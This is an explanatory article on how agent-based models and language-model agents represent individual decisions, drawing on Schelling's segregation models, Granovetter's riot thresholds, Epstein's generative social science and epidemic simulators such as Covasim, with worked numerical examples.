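# Agent-based models and language-model agents: what each can and cannot represent about individual human decisions

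## What are agent-based models and language-model agents, and what does it mean to represent a decision?

An agent-based model (ABM) simulates a population on a computer by simulating its individuals. The modeller gives each simulated person, or agent, explicit rules for what to do, lets the agents interact, and observes the collective result. Researchers use ABMs to study epidemics, traffic, markets, migration and the spread of opinions. A language-model agent is a newer kind of simulated person without hand-written rules. The researcher describes a person and a situation in ordinary language, sends the description to a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT, and takes the reply as what that person does. An agent-based model in which a language model makes some or all of the choices is called a generative agent-based model.

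Agent-based modeling goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation models, which he worked out around 1970 with coins and graph paper. Mark Granovetter's threshold models of crowds followed later that decade, and in 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, an artificial society whose agents migrate, fight, reproduce and pass on diseases. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes rapid growth through the 1990s and early 2000s, followed by a stall from about 2010, as social scientists turned to large digital datasets and critics complained that modellers often just assumed their rules. Language models then revived the field. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) populated a simulated small town with 25 agents, each starting from a one-paragraph description, and had ChatGPT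 write each agent's next action as a sentence.

### The parts of an agent-based model

*Introductory Tutorial* (Macal and North, 2011) divides an agent-based model into the agents, the relationships that determine who interacts with whom, and the environment. The environment is anything outside the agents that can affect them, such as an office, a sick-pay policy or the case count in the morning paper. Modellers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Some accept any independent component of a program, while others require an agent to be able to adapt. For simulating people, a loose definition is enough: a distinct individual with its own characteristics and some way of choosing.

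Running the model means having the agents act repeatedly, usually in time steps of fixed length. *FRED (A Framework for Reconstructing Epidemic Dynamics)* (Grefenstette, Brown and colleagues, 2013) describes an epidemic simulator in which each step is one day. The simulator's agents come from a synthetic US population of about 289 million that matches census data on characteristics such as age, household size and income. Each day, an agent visits the places on its schedule, such as a home and a workplace, and may catch the disease from an infected agent there. An agent with symptoms may drop its schedule and stay home.

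Whether it does so depends on its decision rule, the function that turns an agent's traits, situation and history into an action. FRED's simplest rule is just a probability of staying home when sick, and optional versions let an agent's perceived risk depend on current case numbers. Other fields use very different rules. *Decision-Making in Agent-Based Models of Migration* (Klabunde and Willekens, 2016) describes one model whose agents drift towards high wages like particles in a field, others whose agents maximise expected income, and others that follow psychological theories of intention. Nearly all these models involve chance, so two identical agents in the same circumstances can act differently.

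Researchers usually use agent-based models to study emergence, in which interactions between agents produce a population-level pattern that isn't specified in any agent's rules. Bonabeau (2002), in *Agent-Based Modeling*, gives the example of a traffic jam, which can move backwards along a road while the cars that cause it drive forwards.

In symbols, an ABM agent's action is

a = f(traits, situation, history; parameters) + noise

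where the parameters are numbers that the modeller picks or estimates. Setting them so that the model's output fits observed data is calibration. Take a worker who wakes up with a cough and has to decide whether to go in. One can't add noise to "stay home", so the modeller adds it to a score:

U = θ₀ + θ₁ × (has paid sick days) + θ₂ × (level of local illness)

The worker stays home if U plus a random number is above zero. If the random number follows a logistic distribution, the probability of staying home is 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), which is the logit rule common in economics.

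Survey data can supply the parameter values. *Paid sick days and stay-at-home behavior for influenza* (Piper, Youk and colleagues, 2017) used a US household survey from 2009. Among employees with a flu-like illness, 58% of those with paid sick days missed work for it, against 40% of those without. If we leave local illness aside, θ₀ = −0.41 and θ₁ = 0.73 reproduce both figures. But the survey counts anyone who missed any work during the illness, while a model with daily steps has to determine whether the worker stays home each day. The modeller must therefore choose how the daily decisions are related. If the illness covers three working days and each morning is an independent draw, the daily probabilities have to be about 25% and 16%. If the worker decides once and sticks to it, the probabilities are 58% and 40%.

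### What changes when a language model chooses

A language model can fill the same role in the simulation. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (2026) takes an existing agent-based model, in which a logistic regression governed health choices, and replaces the regression with a language model.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its input is the prompt. For any prompt it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word); the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The part of the prompt that describes who is choosing is the persona, which can be anything from a few demographic facts to a full interview. The simulation then draws the agent's action from a distribution,

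a ~ p(a | prompt)

meaning the probability of each action given that prompt. Traits, situation and history are all still there, but as text.

The sampling temperature, T, controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the software picks it with probability proportional to e^(zᵢ/T). Suppose the question is whether to stay home, the answer is a single word, and at T = 1 "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. At T = 0.5 "yes" rises to 84%, at T = 2 it falls to 60%, and close to zero the answer is always "yes". For a one-word answer this is the logit rule again, with T scaling the noise. (If the model writes out reasons before answering, the probability of each answer depends on every possible chain of reasons, and the formula no longer applies so directly.) But a modeller who wrote U can see why it is high, while the scores zᵢ come from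 billions of parameters that nobody set by hand. Temperature also has no built-in connection to how much real people differ, and near zero a thousand agents with the same prompt all do the same thing.

Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023) built the coughing worker this way in *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*. They used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. The prompt gave the agent's name, age and personality traits, stated that the agent works to earn money, and described the agent's health, for example "has a light cough". In the fullest version, it also gave the percentage of the town newly infected the day before. It then asked whether the agent should stay home all day, and why. On one day, the reply was that an agent called Carol should stay home, and the reasons given were her cough and the risk of spreading the virus.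 On another, the reply was that she should go to work, because infections were fairly low and she needed the money. No one had written a rule for how coughs or money should affect the decision. But the prompt did not mention sick pay, so the agents could not differ in whether they had it.

Williams and colleagues describe this as letting agents decide without the modeller imposing a rule. The modeller doesn't write a decision formula, but the wording of the prompt also influences what the agents choose. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, reran the simulation with small edits to the prompt. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it made no detectable difference. Replacing "knows" with "learns" made the agents more cautious, and adding a clause saying that the agent already had enough savings also shifted the choices. The savings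 result is welcome because money should matter to someone deciding whether to work. The "learns" result is harder to judge. Williams and Hosseinichimeh had predicted it because the word suggests fresh news, but few modellers would expect to have to calibrate the choice of verb in a prompt.

The choice of language model also acts as a parameter. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gave the same prompt to DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, and fitted a logistic function to 462 of its decisions. As with the 2023 agents, symptoms and local infections both made staying home more likely, and the effect of local infections levelled off as they rose. The levelling-off was much stronger with DeepSeek, with a coefficient of −1.77 on the squared term, compared with −0.65 for the 2023 agents. So one can turn p(a | prompt) back into an f with parameters, at least for a choice this simple, but those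 parameters apply only to the model and prompt they were fitted to.

An agent-based model or a language-model agent represents a decision by mapping a person's circumstances to what that person might do. The mapping need not copy anything that happens in a person's head. The reasons Carol gives are also output from the same model, and they may or may not explain her choice. Researchers can, however, check whether the simulated actions match those of people.

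### Four tests, and why they come apart

A model and its target can match in four respects. One example of a target is the group of employees with a flu-like illness in the survey that Piper and colleagues used. About 65% of them had paid sick days, which implies that roughly 52% of the whole group missed work.

The share of sick people who stay home is the aggregate outcome, and an error in it changes the simulated epidemic. *An open-data-driven agent-based model to simulate infectious disease outbreaks* varies one setting, how often sick agents stay home, in a simulation of the Irish town of Schull. The average number infected was 85 when sick agents never stayed home, 43 when they did so half the time, and 1 when they always did.

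Spread is how much people differ from one another, usually given as a standard deviation. For a single yes-or-no choice, the share of people who choose yes already determines the spread. Spread adds information when people choose repeatedly. If people stay home for an average of five out of ten illnesses, for example, the spread shows whether everyone stays home for about five or some people always stay home and others never do.

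Conditional response is how the choice changes with circumstances, such as the 18-point gap between workers with and without sick pay, or the effect of a rise in local cases. Human benchmarks for this are less solid than they look. Workers with sick pay have different jobs from those without it, so the gap doesn't necessarily show how a given worker's choice would change on gaining sick pay. Piper and colleagues still found a 42% higher probability after adjusting for income, education and other factors. But *I probably shouldn't go in today*, a study of sick workers in the Seattle area as COVID-19 emerged, found almost no gap, with 55.2% of those with paid sick leave missing work and 54.2% of those without. Those with leave were more likely to have worked from home, an option that a yes-or-no rule leaves out.

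The last test is person by person: does this particular worker stay home?

The table, calculated from the 2009 figures, shows how much the tests' results can differ. Each row is a possible decision rule for the sick worker, and the last column is the chance that the rule's action for a person matches what that person did.

| Decision rule | Share at home | Spread over ten illnesses (standard deviation) | Gap by sick pay | Persons matched |
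|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin: everyone stays home with probability 52% | 52% | 1.6 | 0 points | 50% |
| Two coins: 58% with sick pay, 40% without, tossed afresh each time | 52% | 1.8 | 18 points | 52% |
| Fixed habits: same proportions, but each person always does the same thing | 52% | 5.0 | 18 points | 52% |
| Best guess: everyone with sick pay stays home, everyone without goes in | 65% | 4.8 | 100 points | 59% |
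| The 2009 survey | 52% | not recorded | 18 points | – |

The one-coin rule gets the share exactly right but would be useless for predicting the effect of a sick-pay law. The two-coin rule gets both the share and the law's effect right, but it predicts individuals barely better than chance, because knowing that 58% of a group stays home doesn't help much in identifying which members do. The best-guess rule predicts individuals best, but because it gives each person the most common action in their group, it overstates the share at home and makes the response to sick pay more than five times too large. Tuning a method to predict particular people can therefore make it worse at representing the population they belong to.

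Two rules for individual behaviour can have the same average and still produce different outcomes in a population. *Is the Person-Situation Debate Important for Agent-Based Modeling and Vice-Versa?* (Sznajd-Weron, Szwabiński and Weron, 2014) compares a group of 1,000 in which 100 people always ignore social pressure with one in which everybody ignores it a tenth of the time. The expected amount of independence is the same. In the simulations, each agent either had or had not adopted an innovation. Four neighbours who agreed could persuade a fifth, and an agent acting independently switched with a set probability, called its flexibility. Flexibility had a large effect on how many agents ended up adopting when everyone was occasionally independent, but none when independence was a fixed trait. If anyone can switch independently, more flexibility means more adopters throughout the population.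 With fixed traits, only the independent minority can switch without social pressure, and the conformists wait for a unanimous group of adopters, which seldom forms while independents are few. These simulations cover only one kind of model.

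## How can simple rules explain what a crowd or a city does?

Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much segregation individual choices could produce without anyone organising it. He introduced his model in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and gave the full account in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971).

His simplest example is a row of 70 people, 35 of each colour, in random order. Everyone wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to share their colour. At the start, 26 people are dissatisfied. Going from left to right, each of them squeezes in at the nearest spot that meets the demand. These moves make some previously content people dissatisfied, and they get a turn afterwards. After two rounds everyone is content, and the row has turned into six blocks of about 12 people each. Around 81% of neighbours now share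 a colour, though nobody asked for more than half. A row of strictly alternating colours would also have satisfied everyone.

### Schelling's board

The better-known version uses a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. Schelling scattered 138 agents over it at random and left the other 70 squares empty. An agent's neighbours are the agents in the eight surrounding squares. If fewer than half of its neighbours share its colour, the agent moves to the nearest empty square where at least half would.

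In the random starting position, 43 agents were dissatisfied, and on average about half of an agent's neighbours shared its colour. Schelling moved the dissatisfied agents one by one until none remained. By then, agents of one colour shared it with about five-sixths of their neighbours, and agents of the other colour with about four-fifths. The number of agents with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When he moved the agents in a different order from the same starting position, he got a different and even more segregated map.

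Each move can cause others. If the two colours are red and blue, a red agent who leaves a mixed area leaves the remaining red agents there with one less red neighbour, and some of them may now have fewer than half their neighbours in their own colour. In its new area, the agent lowers the share of blue neighbours for any blue agents nearby, who may then leave too.

The result depends on how much the agents demand. When they wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like them, Schelling found only slight segregation, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When they wanted half, the ratio was above four to one. Most of the change happened between about 35% and 50%. Some retellings use milder preferences. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (Epstein, 2023) describes segregation among agents who want as few as one in four neighbours to be like them. On Schelling's board,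 even a third wasn't enough for striking separation when the colours were equal in number, but it had more effect when one colour outnumbered the other two to one. The minority then went from one like neighbour for every two unlike ones to two like neighbours for every unlike one.

### Granovetter's crowd

On Schelling's board, all agents of one colour usually have the same preferences. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) builds its model around the differences between people. Its running example is a crowd that may riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the crowd that must have joined before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will riot even if nobody else has, and someone with a threshold of 100% never joins.

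In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If a second person at 2 replaces the person at 1, the person at 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

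The general version needs one equation. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 25%, treating anything below zero as zero. If the standard deviation is 10 points, about 0.6% of the crowd will start unprompted, and the riot stalls before it reaches 1%. If it is 15 points, about 5% start. Putting that into the equation gives 9% at the next step, then 14%, 23%, 46%, 92% and finally everyone. The switch happens at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Just below it the riot settles at around six people in a hundred, and just above it nearly all of them join. The mean threshold is 25% throughout. What changes is the number of people at the low end, who have to carry the riot far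 enough for those in the middle to follow. (With a much wider spread, participation falls again, towards 50%, as more and more people have thresholds they will never reach.)

The spread of people's preferences can matter more than their average. A simulation could match the average person perfectly and still get the outcome wrong because its agents are too alike, and people often complain that language-model agents are too alike.

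Schelling had found a similar effect in a second model, in which a neighbourhood has fixed boundaries and each person has a limit on how far the other group may outnumber their own. Suppose 100 white people and 50 Black people would consider living there, and in each group the limits are spread evenly from a ratio of five to one down to zero. No mixture lasts, typically because white people keep arriving until the Black residents are too outnumbered to stay. Now suppose the 60 least tolerant white people refuse to have any Black neighbours at all, which makes white people less tolerant on average. Those 60 stay away, and by Schelling's equations a mixture of 40 white and 40 Black residents becomes stable.

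Results like these make prediction hard even for someone who knows the rule. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of the crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody willing to join after one person. Just over half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce a large riot. If people also give friends twice the weight of strangers, someone with a threshold of 50% may join when only 48% of the crowd has, because most of his friends are in that 48%.

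Thresholds are also difficult to measure before people act. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried to do this with data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier inferred each woman's threshold from how many others had adopted before her, used 18 villages to relate thresholds to the women's characteristics, and then predicted adoption in the other five. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than ordinary regression. When they explained more than half, it did far better, and many predictions were close to 100% accurate. Granovetter warns that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the women made their choices, so part of the success may be circular.

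### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Epstein's *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science* (1999) turned this way of working into a standard for explanation. He argues that explaining how a social pattern arises requires showing how individuals who interact locally, with limited information and no central control, could produce it. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." He is objecting to economic arguments that prove a pattern would persist once it existed but don't show how people would reach it.

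The standard is useful partly because attempts to grow a pattern can fail. Epstein and colleagues tried to regrow the population history of Long House Valley in Arizona, where the Anasazi people farmed from about 800 until they vanished around 1300. The team reconstructed water, drought and potential maize harvests for every hectare and year, then placed simulated households in the valley that chose homes and fields using only environmental rules. The simulated population rose and fell at the right times and crashed around 1300, but it was generally too large and never disappeared. One interpretation, which Epstein finds intriguing, is that the valley could still have supported some people, but they left for social or institutional reasons missing from the rules.

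If a simulation reproduces a pattern, its rule is sufficient to produce that pattern, but Epstein says explicitly that this makes the rule only a candidate explanation. He gives the example of a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, although real ferns don't grow that way.

Schelling's paper illustrates equifinality, the problem that different rules can produce much the same outcome. Under his original rule, agents wanted half their neighbours to be of their own colour. In one experiment, they instead wanted three neighbours of their own colour in the eight surrounding squares and did not care whether the other squares were empty or held the other colour. The board ended up about as segregated as before. Just over 75% of neighbours were alike and 38% of agents had no neighbours of the other colour, compared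 with roughly 80% and 39% under the original rule. The first rule represents avoiding minority status and the second represents seeking company, but one can't tell from the finished map which motive produced it.

But agents following the two rules respond differently when their neighbourhood changes. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, all of its own colour, and five empty squares around it. If five agents of the other colour move in, an agent that wants at least half its neighbours to be its own colour will leave, because only three of the eight now are. An agent that only wants company will stay. Someone planning new housing would need to know which rule people follow, and couldn't learn that from the existing map alone.

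In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein examined US census data from 1970 to 2000. They found that in most cities, white population flows changed sharply once a neighbourhood's minority share passed a certain point, between 5% and 20% depending on the city. This fits Schelling's idea of tipping, but it doesn't show that the typical white resident's personal limit matched the city's tipping point, since a few intolerant people can set off a cascade. It is also unclear which of Schelling's models suits cities better. According to Davis, Easton and Thies (2025), in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change*, empirical economists have overwhelmingly assumed that people care only about the racial makeup of the location itself and ignore nearby areas.

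*Collective Action and Racial Segregation* (Farrell, 2008) quotes another blogger's more basic objection that people actively enforced racial segregation in American neighbourhoods, and that it was not just a by-product of innocuous choices. Schelling's model may therefore describe a process that could have segregated cities but wasn't the main one that did. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and wrote that his own subject might come third, behind these two, as a social concern.

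Researchers can now search for rival rules automatically. The method, called inverse generative social science, starts from the pattern to be explained and a set of ingredients for rules. A program combines the ingredients at random, keeps the rules whose simulated populations come closest to the pattern, and mutates and recombines them over many generations. Epstein's 2023 essay describes a search for rules that would reproduce drinking trends in New York State. The ingredients included the satisfaction people get from drinking and how much they think others disapprove. Of the eight best rules, a formula with three nested square roots fitted best, and the simplest rule, satisfaction alone, fitted worst. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* reports another search on a model of alcohol use, which also produced many alternative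 rules with different trade-offs.

Epstein calls this an embarrassment of riches and recommends choosing between the candidates with experiments or new data on individuals. I think that step is necessary because the nested square roots fit best, even though hardly anyone would propose them as an account of how people decide to have a drink.

### When individual detail washes out

Sometimes the choice between rules for individual behavior makes little difference to the total. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a market experiment with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that buyers could not pay more than the good was worth to them and sellers could not sell below cost. The market still captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. The auction's rules, rather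 than the traders' intelligence, accounted for nearly all of this efficiency.

That result depends on the auction letting traders keep drawing new offers, though. When *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that assumption, refusing to trade at a loss is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and traders who learn do much better than random ones. So whether psychology matters can depend on the institution people are in.

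Epstein gives another example from a retirement model he built with Robert Axtell. The model best matched US data on when people retire when 10% of agents worked out the optimal age, 5% retired at random and 85% copied the majority of their social network. Most of these agents are far from rational, but the population still reaches an equilibrium. The number of rational agents affects how quickly the population reaches that equilibrium, but doesn't change the equilibrium itself.

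Details about individuals matter less when people choose independently, because the expected total then depends only on the average probability. They matter more when each choice changes the next person's situation, as in Granovetter's crowd near its critical point. Even then, some outcomes are robust. When Granovetter added friendships to his simulations, the crowd with the missing second rioter rarely exceeded five to ten rioters. The full riot of 100, however, collapsed to a single rioter under most of the friendship patterns he tried.

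A dispute over Schelling's model shows how hard it can be to judge in advance which details matter. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) reported that high segregation appeared only if people had a sharp threshold, like the agents on Schelling's board. Segregation largely disappeared when preferences changed smoothly with a neighbourhood's makeup. Since people's answers to survey vignettes suggested smooth preferences, this result counted against Schelling's explanation. But *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy, 2008) replicated the model and found that the results for smooth preferences were wrong. Bruch and Mare had meanwhile discovered an error in their code while preparing it for release. Their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), agreed that smooth preferences can produce segregation if people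 respond strongly enough to race, but maintained that the shape of the preference affects how segregation unfolds.

### What explicit rules make possible

The error was discovered because the rules were explicit enough for other researchers to rebuild the model. Explicit rules also let a modeller vary one parameter over its whole range and rerun the simulation each time, which is called a parameter sweep. Schelling did a small sweep by hand when he raised the demand for like neighbours from a third to a half, and Granovetter did another when he repeated his calculations with different standard deviations. A single run would not have revealed either critical range.

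A modeler can also remove a single rule and keep the rest. In Epstein and Axtell's Sugarscape, agents search a landscape for sugar, and they inherit genes from their parents that determine how far they can see. Agents with good eyesight find more sugar and have more surviving offspring, so average eyesight improves over the generations. Epstein and Axtell ran the simulation with and without a custom by which children inherit their parents' sugar. With inherited sugar, average eyesight ended up worse, because children of rich parents could survive without seeing well. Nobody could run that experiment on a real society, but the result is only established for Sugarscape. How far it holds elsewhere depends on how good the rules are.

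A modeller can also trace an outcome back to its cause. When Granovetter's riot stops at one person, it stops because nobody has a threshold of 1, and anyone can check this by putting someone with that threshold back. Tracing is possible even when a model uses chance. As Epstein points out, computers generate their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, so restarting the model from the same seed produces exactly the same run. Each run is in effect a deduction from the rules and starting conditions.

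### Simple or richer agents

Some modellers keep explicit rules but represent more of each agent's thinking. They use belief-desire-intention agents, a design that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning. The program stores what the agent believes, what it wants, and what it has committed to doing. The coughing worker from the previous section, for example, believes that flu is going round and that her shift is short of staff. She wants her pay and doesn't want to infect her colleagues. She forms the intention to stay home until Thursday, and keeps to it unless she learns something that makes her reconsider. A daily coin toss can't represent such a commitment. But the modeller still has to write rules for how she weighs pay against infection and what makes her reconsider.

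Epstein's own candidate is Agent_Zero, which combines fear, evidence and social influence. Agent i's disposition to act is

Dᵢ = Vᵢ + Pᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(Vⱼ + Pⱼ)

where V is fear, P is the agent's estimate of the danger, and the sum adds the fear and estimates of the other agents in its network, weighted by their influence w. The agent acts when D exceeds a threshold. Fear follows a standard psychological model of conditioning, rising with each bad experience and fading gradually when the experiences stop. The estimate of danger is just the recent frequency of attacks nearby.

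In Epstein's demonstration, agents occupy a territory where some of the inhabitants attack them. Once an occupier's disposition crosses the threshold, it destroys everything within a certain radius, including inhabitants who never attacked anyone. It can keep doing this after the attacks have ended. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the agent's fear is 0.8 after the last attack and fades by 5% a day, and the agent remembers five days of attacks. Five days after the last attack, its estimate of the danger is zero, but its fear doesn't drop below 0.5 until day ten. In between, it keeps killing people it estimates to be harmless. Because dispositions add up across the network, an agent who has never been attacked could also cross the threshold because of other agents' fear.

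The case for simple agents is largely practical. A sweep over two parameters with ten values each covers 100 combinations, while a sweep over ten such parameters covers ten billion. Extra parameters also make equifinality worse, because a more flexible rule can fit the same pattern in more ways. If the outcome comes from the auction rules or from widespread imitation, modelling the agents' psychology in detail adds work without changing the result.

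Richer agents are more useful when someone wants to change what individuals think or feel. A Schelling agent has no fear that better information could reduce, so the model can't be used to compare an information campaign with other policies. Epstein also thinks that modellers who leave out emotion will misunderstand panics and violence. He cites a 1975 experiment by Dolf Zillmann and colleagues, in which people retaliated less when they learned of mitigating circumstances, but only if they were moderately aroused. At extreme levels of arousal, the information made no appreciable difference. This supports giving agents a fear or anger that can persist despite evidence, but it doesn't establish how quickly the feeling should fade or how much weight agents should give to other people's fear. Epstein's demonstration is also set in an invented territory. He calls the modules provisional and says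 he aimed to begin the synthesis, leaving the parts to be improved later.

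## How do epidemic models represent people's choices?

An epidemic ABM must track whether each agent has the disease and whom it meets. A choice affects the epidemic only if it changes one of these or how risky a meeting is. *Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes a COVID-19 simulator that researchers and health officials have used in more than a dozen countries. Most of the simulator's parts are typical of the field.

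### A day in Covasim

Like the FRED simulator, Covasim starts from a synthetic population. It then links the agents in four contact layers: home, school, work and community. In one standard set-up, a working adult averages 16 daily contacts at work and 20 in the community, plus everyone in the household.

An agent who catches the virus becomes infectious after about four and a half days, and any symptoms appear about a day later. Mild cases recover after eight days on average. Others become severe or critical, and some critically ill agents die. The program draws all these durations and outcomes at random, with odds that depend on age. For example, the chance of developing symptoms is 60% for an agent in its twenties and 90% for one in its eighties.

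Each day, an infectious contact at home has about a 5% chance of passing on the virus. At work or school the figure is 1%, and in the community it is 0.5%. An agent with several infectious contacts escapes only if every one of them fails to infect it, so

P(infection today) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where the product runs over the agent's infectious contacts.

Take the worker from the earlier sections, some days before her cough. She is 40 and lives with her partner and two children. Today her partner is infectious, and so are two of her colleagues and one person she passes in a shop. Her chance of escaping is 0.95 × 0.99² × 0.995, or 92.6%, which leaves a 7.4% chance of infection. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and she catches the virus if it is below 0.074. (Covasim also adjusts each probability for the infectious person's viral load, which this example keeps at its average.)

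If she stayed away from work, her risk would fall to 5.5%. If she went in but her partner had tested positive and was isolating, Covasim would cut the risk from him by 70%, and her total risk would fall to 3.9%. On this day, her partner's isolation would reduce her risk more than her staying away from work would.

### What individuals add to the equations

The classic alternative dates from 1927 and has no individuals. The SIR model divides the population into the shares who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and three equations move people between them:

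dS/dt = −βSI
dI/dt = βSI − γI
dR/dt = γI

Here β combines how often people meet with how easily the disease passes between them, and γ is the recovery rate. D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues (2026) explain in *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour* that the model's inventors borrowed this approach from physics and treated people as colliding at random, like gas particles.

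People meet the same people repeatedly. If the worker's partner is infectious for eight days, the partner exposes the same three relatives every day. If each exposure has a 5% chance of passing on the virus, each relative has a 34% chance of catching it from him, and he infects 1.0 of them on average. If the 24 exposures were to 24 different people, he would infect 1.2 on average. With a 20% chance per exposure, the figures would be 2.5 and 4.8. An SIR model treats every exposure as a new random encounter, while an ABM can represent a household running out of people to infect.

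An ABM also records who infected whom, which is necessary for simulating contact tracing. Kerr and colleagues point out that halving the number of contacts and halving the risk per contact produce very similar epidemics. But the two differ in how many people the authorities would have to trace, test and quarantine.

Modellers can add detail to an SIR model by splitting its groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Three disease states, ten age bands, four vaccination histories and two kinds of sick-pay contract make 240 groups. In an ABM, each of these characteristics is just one more attribute of an agent. However, Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that equation-based models are often simpler, faster and more robust, and that many of the most influential COVID-19 models were of this type.

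### Exogenous and endogenous behaviour

The worker in the example hasn't made any choices. She meets her colleagues because the program linked her to them. When people's behaviour changes in Covasim, it is usually because the user has changed a parameter. For example, before new restrictions began in the Seattle area in November 2020, Kerr and colleagues estimated that the restrictions would reduce transmission by 15% and entered that figure into the model.

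Behaviour in an epidemic model is exogenous when the modeller supplies it as an input. The typical example in D'Agnese and colleagues' review is "We assume that the lockdown reduces the contact rate by 70%". Modellers can also use measurements as inputs, such as mobile-phone data on how much people are travelling.

LeJeune, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2024), in *Formulating human risk response in epidemic models*, argue that exogenous models are good at reproducing the past, because the modeller can change transmission whenever the real policy changed. To make a forecast, the modeller must also supply people's future behaviour. An SIR model with a constant transmission rate β produces a single wave, and a second appears only if the modeller schedules people to relax their precautions. Exogenous behaviour can also distort comparisons between policies. They give the example of a vaccination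 model that may overestimate how much vaccination helps because people in it don't start seeing more of each other as cases fall.

In models with endogenous behaviour, the simulated epidemic changes what people do. Rising cases make people careful, their care brings cases down, and then they relax. Covasim users can also model this by writing interventions that respond to the state of the simulation, but they have to come up with the rule for how people respond themselves.

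A model can treat behaviour as endogenous without representing any individual's decisions. One model that LeJeune and colleagues classify as endogenous cuts transmission automatically once deaths reach eight per million people, on the assumption that the government would then impose distancing. Weston, Hauck and Amlôt (2018), in *Infection prevention behaviour and infectious disease modelling*, excluded uniform switches like this from their review because they were looking for individual decisions. The number of models counted as "behavioural" therefore depends a good deal on the definition each review uses.

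### Formulas for endogenous behaviour

The commonest device is an information index, M, a single number that summarises what people have heard about the epidemic. Its general form is

M(t) = ∫ f(I, H, D) · K(t − τ) dτ

where I, H and D are the infections, hospitalisations and deaths at each earlier time τ, f turns them into a level of alarm, and K sets how much weight people give to news of that age. Transmission then falls as M rises. LeJeune and colleagues describe a very simple version in which people respond only to the current share infected:

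β = β₀ / (1 + αI)

Suppose an infected person would infect three others if nobody took precautions, the infection lasts ten days, and α is 200. When 0.1% of the population is infected, people's caution cuts transmission by about a sixth. At 1%, it cuts transmission by two-thirds, so each case infects only one other person and the epidemic stops growing, although nearly everyone is still susceptible. Without this caution, an SIR model with the same numbers would eventually infect 94% of the population.

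Suppose the epidemic starts with 0.1% of people infected and is updated in ten-day rounds. If people respond to the current round's figures, infections rise to just over 0.9% and then slowly fall. If people respond to the previous round's figures, and have none in the first round, infections rise to 1.6% in round four, fall to 0.7% by round seven and climb back to nearly 1% by round eleven. A ten-day delay in the news is enough to cause a second wave without any change in policy.

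The formula gives very little information about any particular person. A two-thirds cut in transmission could mean that everybody sees fewer people, or that some people stay in completely while the rest carry on as normal. An information index can therefore match the aggregate outcome and the average response to case numbers without specifying how responses vary from person to person.

Awareness models add a little detail about behavior by splitting susceptible people into those who are unaware (S) and those who are aware and take precautions (Sₐ). People can become aware through the news, at a rate a(M) × S, or by word of mouth, at a rate b × S × Sₐ. The word-of-mouth term has the same form as the infection term in the SIR model, so caution spreads as a disease does. Caution can also wear off. In one model that LeJeune and colleagues describe, fearful people relax faster when more of the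 population is unafraid or has recovered.

These models treat becoming aware and taking precautions as a single step. D'Agnese and colleagues object that financial or practical obstacles can stop an aware person from acting. A worker without sick pay may know about the outbreak and still go to work.

In imitation models, people copy those who are doing better. If x is the share of people taking precautions, then

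dx/dt = k · x(1 − x) · ΔE

where x(1 − x) reflects how often people who behave differently meet, ΔE is how much better off someone would be taking precautions, and k is how readily people switch. ΔE rises with infections, hospitalisations and deaths, and falls with the cost of the precautions. In an agent-based version, an agent typically picks another agent, compares how well their strategies have paid off, and copies the other if it has done better.

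In this equation, if x is zero, dx/dt is zero too, so nobody can be the first to put on a mask, however deadly the disease. The population has no equivalent of Granovetter's rioter with a threshold of zero unless the modeller adds one. Imitation can also spread risky behaviour. Weston and colleagues describe a model whose agents tend to copy people who look healthy, whether those people have been careful or have taken risks without falling ill.

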